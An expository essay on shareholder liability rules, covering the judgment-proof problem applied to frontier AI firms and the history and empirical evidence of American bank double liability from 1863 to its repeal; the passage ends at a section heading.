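# Double liability for bank shareholders, unlimited shareholder liability for torts, and the owners of AI firms

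## Limited liability and the ceiling on what owners can lose

A corporation holds property and owes debts separately from its shareholders. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company cannot pay its debts, its creditors divide its assets, the shares become worthless, and the rest of the debt goes unpaid. This has been the prevailing rule in the United States and elsewhere for more than a century, with some exceptions. Until the 1930s, for example, most American bank shareholders could be required to pay a further sum if their bank failed. The usual defence of limited liability is that it makes investors willing to put money into risky ventures. But it also encourages excessive risk-taking and moves part of the losses onto the public, according to *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown* (Simkovic 2018).

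Lawyers now ask how limited liability affects AI companies because a disaster involving an advanced AI system could cost more than the system's developer is worth. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that the spread of AI agents, which can act on websites and in users' accounts, has made questions of liability more urgent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, is promoting a model bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if no one can prove they were careless.

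### Creditors who agreed to the risk and creditors who did not

Some of a failed company's creditors chose to deal with it. These contract creditors include lenders, suppliers and bondholders. Others are tort victims, people whom the company injured. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as a negligent injury, for which a court can award damages.)

In 1991 the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman argued in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that limited liability makes sense toward contract creditors but not toward tort victims. A lender can check a company's net assets before lending, charge more if they are small, or require the owners to guarantee the loan personally. The two sides can bargain away limited liability, so Simkovic treats it as uncontroversial toward lenders. Someone run over by a company's truck had no chance to bargain, and the owners alone decided how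 much property would be available to pay the claim.

Customers and employees are harder to classify, since they have contracts with the company that injures them. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether people in the victim's position could have judged the risk beforehand and refused to deal with the company. By that test, a business that buys an AI service knowing its faults is a contract creditor for many of its losses, while a stranger who catches a disease engineered with the service's help is an involuntary creditor.

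Bank depositors and holders of banknotes were contract creditors too, which affects how the banking evidence should be interpreted. Salter, Veetil and White (2017) point out in *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* that a bank without deposit guarantees might choose to put its shareholders' own money at risk, because safer deposits attract customers at lower interest rates. A company does not have the same commercial reason to reassure strangers it might injure.

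### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

In the model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that care, *L* is the harm if one happens, and *y* is the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)L*. If *y* is smaller than *L*, an injurer who has no insurance, must pay for any accident he causes, and cares only about the average outcome will instead minimise *x* + *p(x)y*. Since this expression does not include *L*, a larger harm does not change how much care he takes.

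The ceiling on owners' losses is the same whatever the penalty is for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion promises to forfeit $500 billion if it breaks a safety commitment. Its owners stand to lose $100 billion, the same as if it had promised to forfeit only that much. If the breach also injures people, the same $100 billion has to cover both the forfeit and the damages. The ceiling is the firm's value on the day of the loss, and an early investor's share of that value may be far more than the investor originally paid in.

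Now take a firm worth $100 billion that runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $0.3 billion a year would halve that chance, removing a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. The expected harm falls by $0.5 billion a year, so the precaution is worth its price to society. What it is worth to the owners depends on how much they can be made to pay:

| Rule | Most the owners can lose | What the precaution saves them each year | Worth $0.3 billion a year to them? |
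|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $100 billion | $0.05 billion | No |
| One further charge equal to the firm's value | $200 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| Unlimited liability that the owners can pay | $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | Yes |

The second charge doubles the owners' incentive to take the precaution but does not change their decision. Their exposure would have to reach $600 billion, six times the value of the firm, before the precaution paid for itself. If the precaution cost only $0.08 billion a year, the second charge would be enough to change their decision.

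These figures assume strict liability, under which the firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found the problem milder under this rule because taking proper care removes the liability. If a court counted the precaution in the example as reasonable care, buying it would spare the owners all of their expected loss instead of half. The exposure needed would fall to $300 billion, which is still more than twice the firm's value. Axios describes the choice between these two rules as a core dispute over AI agents.

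Limited liability can lead owners to do too much of a risky activity, as well as take too little care. With the precaution in place, the business in the example costs society $0.8 billion a year, of which $0.3 billion is the precaution and $0.5 billion is the remaining expected harm. It should run only if its benefits, after ordinary costs, exceed $0.8 billion. Under limited liability and strict liability for harm, the owners will skip the precaution and run the business whenever those benefits exceed $0.1 billion.

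Liability insurance could in principle close the gap, since the firm would pay for a remote risk every year through its premium. But judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 insured himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have borne. For the firm in the example, full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion a year if it did not take the precaution, and $0.9 billion of that would protect other people. The firm also could not find such a policy. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company.

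Owners can also lower the ceiling on their losses. LoPucki notes in *Against Limited Liability* (2026) that no general American law requires a company to hold minimum capital or carry liability insurance, and that a parent company can take a dangerous subsidiary's profits as dividends before anything goes wrong. Borrowing has a similar effect, because secured lenders collect before tort victims in a bankruptcy. The ceiling also reduces payments to victims even when the company survives. In an illustration from Hansmann and Kraakman, a company with $3 billion of net assets causes $10 billion of damage. Its victims may well settle for $2.5 billion, since $3 billion is the most they could win at trial.

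Economists have raised objections to the simple model. One, which Trout credits to T. Randolph Beard, is that a firm facing ruin pays for safety partly with other people's money. If the disaster happens anyway, the money spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims. Safety therefore costs the owners a little less than it appears to. The effect shrinks as disaster becomes less likely, and in the example it is about $150,000 a year, too little to matter.

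Trout also objects that the model counts only a firm's present money and leaves out future profits, the privileges it would lose in bankruptcy, and everything its managers care about besides money. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident. The example already includes the future profits that investors expect, because it uses the firm's market value. The rest of the objection is a fair point about how careful a firm will be overall. Managers who fear disgrace, or who do not want to kill anyone, may buy the precaution under any liability rule. If they would not otherwise buy it, raising the penalty beyond what the firm can pay will not persuade them.

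A penalty below the ceiling can still work if courts impose it more often. The Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. Suppose the firm in the example has ten such near misses for every disaster, and the precaution halves those as well. A penalty of a little over $50 billion for each near miss would then make the precaution worth buying, and the firm could pay the penalty. A post from LawAI, a research organisation concerned with law and AI, concedes that the scheme would not work for dangers that give no warning.

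### The forms of extended liability

The other option is to raise the ceiling through extended liability, which means any rule that makes shareholders lose more than they invested when the company cannot pay its debts. Salter and colleagues illustrate this with a share whose par value, the face value printed on it, is $100. If the company fails, the shareholder may have to pay up to $100 more under double liability and up to $200 more under triple liability. Under unlimited liability, shareholders must cover all the unpaid debt.

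The extra amount that owners owe under double liability thus depends on par value. The second row of the table overstates this amount by using the firm's full market value instead. When shares trade at many times par, the extra amount is small compared with what the owners have already lost.

Hansmann and Kraakman point out that unlimited liability only moves the limit on a shareholder's losses back to the point of personal bankruptcy. In the example, the shortfall after the firm's assets are gone is $900 billion, so shareholders would owe nine dollars for every dollar of stock they had held. The result in the last row of the table holds only if the owners have that much.

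Unlimited liability also requires a rule for dividing the shortfall among shareholders. Under pro rata liability, each shareholder owes a portion of the shortfall proportional to their stock. Under joint and several liability, any shareholder can be made to pay all of it. Salter and colleagues cite British banks as an example of joint and several liability and California banks as an example of pro rata liability. Hansmann and Kraakman illustrate the difference with a hotel company in which a wealthy investor owns 5 percent and two hoteliers with hardly any money own the rest. A fire causes damage that exceeds the company's assets by $200 million. Under joint and several liability, the investor can owe the full $200 million. Under pro rata liability, the investor owes $10 million, and the victims must seek the other $190 million from the hoteliers, who cannot pay most of it.

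Joint and several liability therefore gives rich shareholders a reason to check the company's insurance, its safety and their fellow shareholders' finances. These checks are expensive, and hardly practical in a company with thousands of shareholders. Pro rata liability makes most of them unnecessary, but it lets poor shareholders avoid paying their share.

### Deterring harm and paying victims

Friedman separates two problems that arise when an AI firm cannot pay for a catastrophe: the firm has too little reason to prevent it, and the victims go uncompensated. A rule can reduce one problem without reducing the other. In the example, making the owners pay an additional amount equal to the firm's value would raise the sum available to victims from $100 billion to $200 billion. The firm would still decline the precaution, so the disaster would be just as likely.

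Other measures also differ in whether they compensate victims or encourage care. A public fund can pay victims without making anyone more careful. The threat of prison can deter careless managers, even those with no money left to lose, but it does not compensate victims, and Shavell notes that criminal punishment is costly to impose. Compulsory insurance pays victims, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer cannot, a fully insured firm in Shavell's model takes no care.

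Extending liability to shareholders can help compensate victims if the shareholders have money. Shavell observes that it can reduce the risk only if they can also control what the injurer does. A pensioner with a few shares, for example, can help pay for an accident but has no power to order a safety test.

The amount of damages that deters best may also differ from the amount that fully compensates victims. Hansmann and Kraakman note that a risk-averse owner can become too cautious if he faces the full damages, so a court might do better to award less. They add that this applies mainly to individuals with much of their wealth in one small company. A parent corporation or a diversified shareholder can generally bear the full damages.

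## How American double liability worked and what receivers collected

From 1863 to the 1930s, most shareholders of American national banks had double liability, meaning they could be required to pay a second time if their bank failed. In 1939, the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who chartered and supervised these banks, published results for 2,973 receiverships, including how much receivers had demanded from shareholders and how much they collected.

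### From state charters to the National Bank Act

American banks in the early nineteenth century issued their own paper money, so they owed money to noteholders as well as depositors. States tried several ways of protecting these creditors. Pennsylvania adopted double liability in 1808 and dropped it in 1810 (Bodenhorn 2015, *Double Liability at Early American Banks*). Massachusetts, Maine and Rhode Island at first imposed it only when a bank failed through mismanagement. Creditors there could spend years in court trying to prove mismanagement, which made the protection less useful. In 1833 Rhode Island moved to unlimited liability regardless of why a bank failed. New York replaced double liability in 1829 with a state scheme that insured banknotes.

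New York's constitutional convention of 1846 reinstated double liability for bank shareholders, effective in 1850. Indiana, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin adopted versions of the rule between 1850 and 1852, by which time about half the states had it. Most of the six adopted it along with "free banking", which let anyone who met fixed conditions open a bank without a special act of the legislature.

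Free banks had to hold bonds to back their notes, which protected noteholders but not depositors. Bodenhorn finds that states with free banking were 17 percent more likely to adopt double liability, and that states with large deposits relative to notes were also more likely to adopt it. On this evidence, legislators used double liability mainly to protect the creditors the bonds did not cover. Massachusetts and Pennsylvania are exceptions, since in 1850 both states limited the liability to debts on banknotes.

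The U.S. Congress created national banks in an act of 25 February 1863, and section 12 of that act imposed double liability on their shareholders. *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks* (Tufts and Tufts, 2021) identifies New York's rule as the model for the federal one, but dates the federal rule a year late, to 1864.

Senator John Sherman of Ohio explained the clause to the Senate on 9 February 1863. He said that noteholders, depositors and other creditors "should have something more than the stock to fall back upon", and that a further sum equal to the stock would put them "beyond all danger". The Senate Finance Committee also considered a detailed procedure for collecting the money but left it out so as not to burden the bill. Sherman expected later Congresses to supply one.

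The *National Bank Act* replaced the 1863 law in June 1864 and filled part of the gap. It let receivers enforce shareholders' liability. It also made shareholders responsible "equally and ratably, and not one for another", so each owed only a pro rata share of the shortfall, still capped at the par value of their shares. The act set par at $100 a share and required every director to own at least ten shares, so each director could owe at least $1,000 if the shortfall was large enough.

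The 1864 act exempted executors, guardians and trustees from personal liability on shares they held for others, although the estate or trust fund was still liable. It also let existing state banks with at least $5 million of paid-in capital and a surplus of 20 percent join the national system without double liability. In *Laurent v. Anderson* (1934), the Sixth Circuit thought Congress had made these concessions to attract state banks, because executors and trustees owned much of their stock.

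State banks remained under state law, and most states came to follow the federal example. In 1910, 31 states imposed double liability on the banks they chartered, while Colorado imposed triple liability and California imposed unlimited liability, according to *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013). After the banking panic of 1907, Nevada, New Hampshire, Arizona, Arkansas, Oregon and Mississippi adopted double liability between 1911 and 1914. Idaho's supreme court ruled double liability unconstitutional in 1923. In 1929, 38 states had double liability or a stricter rule.

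### From a bank's failure to a shareholder's payment

A national bank's shareholders owed nothing extra until the Comptroller acted. Under the 1864 act, a noteholder who could not exchange a note for lawful money could have a notary record the refusal. The Comptroller then sent an agent to investigate and could appoint a receiver if satisfied that the bank was in default. The bank had ten days from the agent's appointment to ask a federal court to stop the proceedings.

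The receiver took over the bank's books and assets, collected its loans, and sold its property and doubtful debts with a court's permission. If this did not cover the bank's debts, the Comptroller set an assessment on the shares, and the receiver could sue any shareholder who did not pay. The proceeds went to the U.S. Treasurer. The Comptroller advertised for claims for three months and paid each creditor the same fraction of their proven claim, usually in several instalments. Anything left after that went to the shareholders.

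Shareholders fought these demands in court for decades. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, whose 1992 history of double liability is the standard account, counted more than 50 U.S. Supreme Court decisions that upheld the system and hundreds more in lower courts.

Liquidating a bank could take years, but courts let the Comptroller assess shareholders several times, so depositors did not have to wait until the final shortfall was known. Shareholders gained little by stalling, because they owed interest from the date of the assessment. One shareholder's insolvency did not increase what the others owed.

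Courts also refused to let shareholders set their deposits off against their assessments. Suppose a shareholder owes a $100 assessment on stock in a failed bank and also has $100 on deposit there. If the bank can pay depositors 60 cents on the dollar, set-off would give the shareholder the full value of the deposit while other depositors lost 40 percent. Under the courts' rule, the shareholder paid the $100 assessment and then waited with the other depositors for $60. In a case about Boston's Pacific National Bank, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise refused to credit a shareholder for money he had paid to the bank in January 1882, before its final liquidation.

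Shareholders who expected their bank to fail had good reason to sell, so the law tried to distinguish real sales from evasions. Sellers who acted in good faith and kept no interest in the shares were generally free of the liability, even if the buyer turned out to be unable to pay. But sellers whose names stayed on the bank's books usually remained liable, since creditors relied on the list of shareholders to judge how much they could recover. The bank had to keep that list open to creditors and send a copy to the Comptroller every July. Courts excused sellers who had tried to report the sale but whose bank had neglected to record it.

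Under Section 23 of the Federal Reserve Act, anyone who sold shares within 60 days before the bank failed, or sold shares knowing that failure was coming, had to pay whatever the buyer could not. Some insiders "sold" shares to a penniless associate but remained the true owners, and receivers could pursue those insiders too. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944) that a parent who gave shares to young children stayed liable even if the gift was innocent and the bank was sound at the time.

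A shareholder's liability continued after death. If a shareholder died after the receivership had begun and the shares were still in probate, the receiver could claim the assessment from the estate. Under state law, the receiver had no priority over the estate's other unsecured creditors.

### The Banco Kentucky litigation

Holding companies were a harder problem. If a holding company owns nothing but a bank's shares, the receiver can win a judgment against it and still collect almost nothing. The holding company in *Anderson v. Abbott* had other property, but little of it could be used to pay an assessment.

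The managers of the National Bank of Kentucky and the Louisville Trust Company formed the BancoKentucky Company, usually called Banco, in Delaware in July 1929. Shareholders of the two banks exchanged their holdings for Banco shares. Banco's certificates described its shares as fully paid and non-assessable, and its charter stated that shareholders' property would not be liable for its debts. Banco also sold shares for about $9.9 million in cash, though buyers had borrowed about $6 million of this from the two banks.

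Banco spent most of the cash on stakes in eight more banks, whose shares also carried double liability. It paid $2 million for a promissory note from its own president. The note never yielded a payment, and the sale of its collateral raised only about $440,000. The National Bank of Kentucky failed in November 1930, little more than a year after Banco opened.

In February 1931 the Comptroller assessed the bank's shareholders $4 million. Banco argued that it was not a shareholder, because six trustees held the bank's stock on its behalf and the law exempted people who held stock in trust. The Sixth Circuit rejected this in 1934 because Banco was the real owner, since it drew the dividends and could direct the votes, and because it had accepted the liability in the terms of its trust certificates. The receiver won a judgment for the full amount he sought from Banco and collected about $90,000.

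The receiver then sued Banco's own shareholders for the rest. Two lower courts dismissed the claim, finding that Banco's founders had acted in good faith and had not formed it to escape double liability. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, 5 to 4. Justice William O. Douglas accepted that the founders were honest but held that their motives were irrelevant. Shareholders who put a company between themselves and the bank while keeping their investment and control remained liable unless the company had resources to match the risk. Banco's only real protection for one bank's depositors was stock in other banks, which was likely to lose its value at the same time.

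The ruling also covered investors who had bought Banco shares for cash and never owned stock in the bank. Douglas compared two people who each start with $10,000. One buys bank shares and exchanges them for Banco shares. The other gives the cash to Banco, which uses it to buy bank shares. They end up with the same investment, and Douglas saw no reason to hold only one of them liable. Each Banco share carried the liability of the bank shares, or fractions of shares, that it represented.

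Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in dissent that investors had paid Banco more than twice the $4 million assessment in cash. He argued that the original shareholders' transfer of their bank stock was either valid, and ended their liability, or invalid, and left all of it in place. The majority had instead held that the transfer reduced their liability without ending it. Jackson's objection has some force as legal logic, but the cash figure is a misleading measure of Banco's ability to pay, because the banks had lent so much of that money and Banco soon spent it.

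The decision was narrower than Tufts and Tufts's summary of it as a rule that assessments passed through a holding company to its shareholders. Douglas distinguished Banco from an investment trust that holds some bank stock in a diversified portfolio, and the reasoning depended on Banco's lack of free assets. Another holding company had kept cash or its equivalent equal to its whole liability on bank stocks, and some had written into their charters that their own shareholders would pay assessments. In 1933 Congress required holding companies to keep reserves of marketable assets if they wanted to vote their national bank shares.

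Even after the receiver won, payment was slow. The receiver had to sue Banco's shareholders wherever they lived, and those in Ohio and Pennsylvania were still contesting the claims under state time limits when their cases reached the U.S. Supreme Court. *Anderson v. Yungkau* (1947) concerned seven suits that the receiver had begun in eastern Kentucky in 1936. When the Court decided it, the bank had been closed for more than 16 years and some of the defendants were executors.

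### What receivers collected

Across all national bank receiverships up to 1939, receivers assessed shareholders $181 million and collected $95 million, or 52 percent. Tufts and Tufts calculate that this was about 16 percent of the $593.3 million that went to the banks' unsecured creditors, most of whom were depositors. These creditors had proved claims of $942.9 million, so they recovered 63 cents on the dollar. Without the $95 million, they would have recovered about 53 cents, ignoring the cost of collecting it.

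A simple example shows why the gain was not larger. A bank has $900,000 of deposits and $100,000 of capital at par, so it starts with $1 million of assets. It fails, and the receiver sells the assets for $750,000. The shortfall is $150,000, which exceeds the shareholders' maximum liability, so the Comptroller assesses them the full $100,000. What depositors get then depends on how much of this the receiver can collect:

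| Share of the assessment collected | Shareholders pay | Depositors receive, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| None (single liability) | $0 | 83% |
| 17.8% (10th percentile of actual receiverships) | $17,800 | 85% |
| 52% (median) | $52,000 | 89% |
| 85.3% (90th percentile) | $85,300 | 93% |
| All | $100,000 | 94% |

At the typical rate of collection, depositors gain about six cents on the dollar. Even if every shareholder pays in full, depositors still lose $50,000, because the bank's shortfall exceeds the par value of the shares, which caps shareholders' liability. Receivership expenses reduce the payout further. Tufts and Tufts put them at roughly 7 to 11 percent of the assets the receiver took over, or $70,000 to $110,000 here. The receiver would incur most of these expenses under either liability rule, but their total is more than shareholders would typically pay.

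The percentiles in the table come from the 2,537 receiverships in which the Comptroller levied an assessment, and exclude another 162 in which he levied none. The middle half of these 2,537 receiverships collected between 32.8 and 71.1 percent, so a depositor's protection depended heavily on who owned the bank.

The collection rate also depended on where the bank was. Receivers collected 85.4 percent of assessments in Delaware, 75.2 percent in Massachusetts and 74.7 percent in New Hampshire, but only 25.1 percent in Nevada and 16.3 percent in the District of Columbia. Rates were lower west of the Mississippi, except in Utah and California. Tufts and Tufts do not explain the differences. The age and wealth of the eastern states may be part of the reason, but some places had so few failures that one or two banks could change their averages substantially. New Hampshire's rate, for example, is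 based on assessments of just $233,000.

Shareholders often had trouble paying because the event that triggered the assessment had also hurt them. Hendrickson (2014), in *Contingent Liability, Capital Requirements, and Financial Reform*, notes that many were managers or directors of the bank and faced insolvency themselves. Their shares had become worthless, and a slump that ruined a local bank could easily have damaged their farms and businesses too.

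The size of the bank's capital also limited collections, because an assessment on shareholders could raise a substantial sum only where capital was large. The median failed national bank had capital equal to 13.5 percent of its assets, but a tenth of the banks had less than 6.2 percent and another tenth had more than 43.7 percent. In the median receivership, assessments supplied 9.6 percent of all the money the receiver raised, and in a tenth of receiverships they supplied at least 27.6 percent.

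Macey and Miller also found that receivers collected a little over half of what they demanded. By their count, receivers recovered $68.4 million from shareholders between 1865 and 1934, or 28.3 percent of the losses of all creditors of failed national banks. The later total of $95 million is higher at least partly because it includes collections up to 1939, when receivers were still winding up banks that had failed in the Depression. The $95 million equals 27 percent of the roughly $350 million that creditors never recovered, or 21 percent of what they would have lost without any assessments.

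Hendrickson calls the era of double liability largely a success, citing another of Macey and Miller's figures, that depositors lost only 0.044 percent of total liabilities from 1865 to 1934. That percentage is so small that it must be a share of the liabilities of all national banks, most of which were open and sound. It means that failures were rare relative to the size of the system, but depositors in the banks that did fail lost a far larger share of their money.

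*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a study of 2,935 national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934, gives a better idea of how large the losses were before shareholders paid anything. On average, receivers raised enough from a bank's assets to cover 75 percent of its debts, and creditors faced a loss in 81 percent of failures. The assets fetched 51 percent of their stated value on average. The 75 percent figure is not directly comparable with the Comptroller's 63 percent, because it counts every bank equally and ignores costs. The Comptroller's figure gives large banks more weight and covers only what was left for unsecured creditors after expenses and secured claims.

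In the example, the typical assessment is worth six cents per dollar of deposits, so depositors can be repaid in full only if the assets already cover about 94 percent of deposits. Correia and colleagues found that assets covered between 85 and 100 percent of debts in about a fifth of failures, and less than 70 percent in more than a third. If the assets in the example had fetched the average 51 percent of their stated value, depositors would have received 57 cents on the dollar without assessments and 62 cents with them. Sherman's "beyond all danger" was wrong for most failed banks. Tufts and Tufts acknowledge this but still judge the policy favourably.

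These figures don't measure deterrence, because receivers kept accounts only for banks that failed. If double liability made owners more cautious, or led them to voluntarily close a weak bank while it could still pay everyone, the effect would not appear in those accounts. Perfect deterrence would have meant no failures and no collections. Macey and Miller found that creditors recovered more from failed banks with double liability than from failed banks with single liability, but that is also evidence about compensation.

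The effect of the uncollected 48 percent on incentives is also unclear. Some shareholders did not pay because they were judgment-proof, and a larger penalty could not have deterred them more. Others may have moved their property out of reach, which would have made the threat to them weaker than it looked. The totals do not separate the two groups. An investor who expected to pay the average amount would have counted about another 52 cents at risk for each dollar of par value, but a wealthy shareholder with property in the bank's town could expect to pay in full.

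### Repeal

Congress ended double liability in stages. The Banking Act of June 1933 removed it from national bank shares issued after that date. The Banking Act of 1935 let banks end the liability on their older shares from 1 July 1937, if they gave six months' notice. Most prominent national banks did so on the first day they could, according to newspaper reports cited by Mitchener and Richardson.

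States came under pressure to follow, because their banks could switch to national charters. Thirty-five states removed double liability from both new and existing shares, although several first had to amend their constitutions. Vermont kept the liability only on stock issued before March 1935.

A few national banks never gave notice. In 1953 Congress told the Comptroller to publish the notice for them, which ended the liability six months later. A 1959 act repealed the two sections of the U.S. Code that had imposed double liability and removed from Title 12 the receiver's duty to enforce it.

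Historians disagree about why double liability ended so quickly after 70 years. One explanation is that it had failed to protect depositors. About 9,000 banks failed in the Depression, and many of their shareholders could not pay. Mitchener and Richardson attribute this view to the economist Vincens, who wrote in 1957 that the costs of the system had become too great. But depositors in failed banks had been losing money since the 1860s, and the overall collection rate does not appear to have collapsed. It is a little over half both in Macey and Miller's data, which end in 1934, and in the Comptroller's, which end in 1939. These totals cover seven decades and could hide a few very bad years, but the number of failures seems a more likely cause of the change in opinion than a sudden fall in what each receiver collected.

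Macey and Miller put more weight on the shareholders. Many people had bought bank stock during the stock market boom of the 1920s, and others had inherited it from relatives once involved with the bank. They had no part in running the bank and little ability to check on those who did. When banks began to fail, these shareholders received demands for money they had never expected to owe. Their resentment would explain why Congress eventually relieved existing shareholders, but not why the act of 1933 left the liability on existing shares in place.

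That act makes more sense as an attempt to get investors to put new money into the banks. In 1933, few people would buy stock in a struggling bank if they could lose their investment twice. Double liability may also have hindered the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency that bought preferred stock in banks. Removing the liability only from new shares addressed both problems and preserved depositors' claims on holders of the old shares.

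The remaining explanation is deposit insurance, which Congress introduced in the 1933 act by creating the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Insured depositors had less reason to care whether a bank's shareholders were rich. The economists Kane and Wilson argued in 1996 that the stockholders of large banks had benefited from double liability until the early 1930s, but that few bankers had any interest in defending it after deposit insurance arrived. At least 15 states dropped double liability only for banks that joined the FDIC, which suggests that legislators saw insurance as a replacement.

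Legislators also replaced part of the shareholders' liability with money held inside the bank. In 1934 the Comptroller proposed that if double liability ended, each national bank should build up a surplus equal to its common stock to restore creditors' protection. Congress adopted a version of this in 1935, requiring national banks to retain a tenth of their net earnings until the surplus reached that level. At least 12 states made a larger surplus a condition of ending double liability. A receiver could collect the surplus without suing anyone, but unlike the shareholders' own property, it could already be gone by the time the bank failed.

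## Comparisons of banks under single and double liability

Economists have compared banks with and without double liability to find out whether it prevented failures, which receivers' accounts cannot show. American law made this possible because national banks had double liability everywhere, while state-chartered banks followed the law of their own state. For example, state banks in New Jersey had single liability, while national banks in New Jersey and state banks in neighboring New York had double liability.

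Neither comparison alone isolates the effect of liability. New York and New Jersey had different economies, and national banks generally had to hold more capital and larger reserves than state banks, could lend less against real estate, and faced stricter supervisors. Several studies therefore combine the two comparisons in a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the gap between state and national banks in a place where both had double liability, so the gap must come from something else, such as supervision. Then they measure the same gap in a place where only the national banks had double liability, and attribute any excess to the liability rule. This works only if the other differences between state and national banks have the same effect in both places.

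### Bank failures in neighbouring states

The most detailed comparison of failures is *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), which covers the Great Depression. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues paired areas of six single-liability states (Alabama, Connecticut, Missouri, New Jersey, Tennessee and Virginia) with neighbouring areas of six double-liability states (Georgia, Kentucky, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Pennsylvania). They kept each pair within one Federal Reserve district because the regional Reserve Banks responded to the Depression differently. They also looked for neighbours whose national banks had failed at similar rates, and left out states that had tried deposit insurance.

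Bank size also complicated the comparison, because small banks failed far more often than large ones and the state banks in the double-liability states were on average four times as large as those in the single-liability states. The comparison therefore included only banks with a counterpart of similar size across the border. This left eight pairs and 4,222 state banks, counting the banks of Georgia and part of Kentucky twice because each area was in two pairs.

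A bank counted as distressed if it closed for good, closed temporarily, sold itself to another bank, or had to raise new capital to replace losses. Between the end of 1928 and February 1933, 28.6 percent of the double-liability banks became distressed, compared with 37.0 percent of the single-liability banks, a rate 29 percent higher. If the rule made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about three times in a hundred. Single-liability banks had a higher distress rate in all eight pairs, by 1.8 to 14.9 percentage points.

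Adding national banks, and dropping state banks that had no national bank of similar size, gives these shares of banks in trouble:

| | Double-liability states | Single-liability states |
|---|---|---|
| State banks | 28.5% | 35.8% |
| National banks (double liability everywhere) | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| Gap | 4.8 points | 14.8 points |

The gap is 10 points wider where state banks had single liability. This estimate is larger than the first but less certain, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

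The national banks also give reason to doubt that liability explains the largest of the eight gaps, the one between Missouri and Kentucky. Missouri's state banks did much worse than Kentucky's, but so did Missouri's national banks, by 15.1 points, even though their shareholders had double liability. Adjusted for this difference, Missouri's single-liability banks did slightly better than Kentucky's state banks. Missouri probably just had a harder Depression. In the other seven pairs, single-liability banks still did worse.

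The sample contains thousands of banks but only twelve states, so any other difference between the states' laws could distort the result. Aldunate and colleagues compared capital and reserve requirements, limits on lending, the quality of supervision and the rules on opening branches. None was consistently looser in the single-liability states. When they controlled for all of these at once, the gap fell from 8.4 to 6.3 points. They attribute the drop to using too many controls for so few states, which is plausible, but the smaller figure is also a reasonable estimate. All six double-liability states had settled their liability rules by 1893, so the rules were not a response to the Depression.

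Owners who liked risk might also have chosen state charters to get limited liability. In a comparison restricted to state banks with too little capital to qualify for a national charter, the gap was, if anything, larger, though only four of the pairs had enough such banks. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) examined the same question using the six states that adopted double liability between 1911 and 1914. If limited liability had been attracting banks to state charters, the share of banks with state charters should have fallen once it ended. The share fell in Arkansas, rose in Arizona and New Hampshire, and barely changed overall.

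### Closures and takeovers

The 29 percent figure depends on what counts as distress. Most of the difference comes from takeovers:

| What happened to the bank | Double liability | Single liability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for good | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Another bank took it over | 8.5% | 14.4% |
| Closed temporarily | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Raised capital to replace losses | 2.1% | 2.8% |

Chance alone would produce a difference in permanent closures this large about one time in three. The difference is statistically convincing only when closures and takeovers are added together, which brings it to 9 points. This may explain why a 2005 study by Mitchener, using county data for 1929 to 1933, found no significant relation between shareholder liability and bank suspensions. Aldunate and colleagues cite Mitchener's study as conflicting evidence, but their own result for suspensions alone is much the same.

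Takeovers can reasonably be treated as a form of failure. Merging banks wrote down their paid-in capital in 84 percent of the takeovers for which figures survive. If the acquired banks incurred all of the losses, they lost 65 percent of their paid-in capital on average. Slightly more weak banks closed for good in single-liability states than in double-liability states. This is evidence against another explanation for the takeovers, that weak banks found buyers more easily in single-liability states because the buyer's own shareholders had less to lose from taking on doubtful debts. If that were so, fewer weak banks should have closed there.

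The distinction matters more to creditors because an acquiring bank typically took over the deposits along with the assets, so depositors at the acquired bank could keep their money. Much of the extra trouble under single liability therefore probably cost shareholders more than it cost depositors.

It is also unclear what the single-liability banks had done to get into more trouble. In 1928 they had almost the same ratio of debts to assets as the double-liability banks, and a similar ratio of cash to deposits. Aldunate and colleagues infer that they had made riskier loans, or had gambled after their first losses in the hope of recovering. Official records of why banks suspended give this some support. The main reason for the additional closures was "slow paper", meaning loans that borrowers did not repay on time, while heavy withdrawals contributed only about 30 percent as much. But the inference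 can't be confirmed from the balance sheets, because in several states they combined loans and securities on one line.

Aldunate and colleagues' study does not seem to have been published in a journal. In July 2026, an index of economics papers listed only working-paper versions, all from 2021.

### New York and New Jersey

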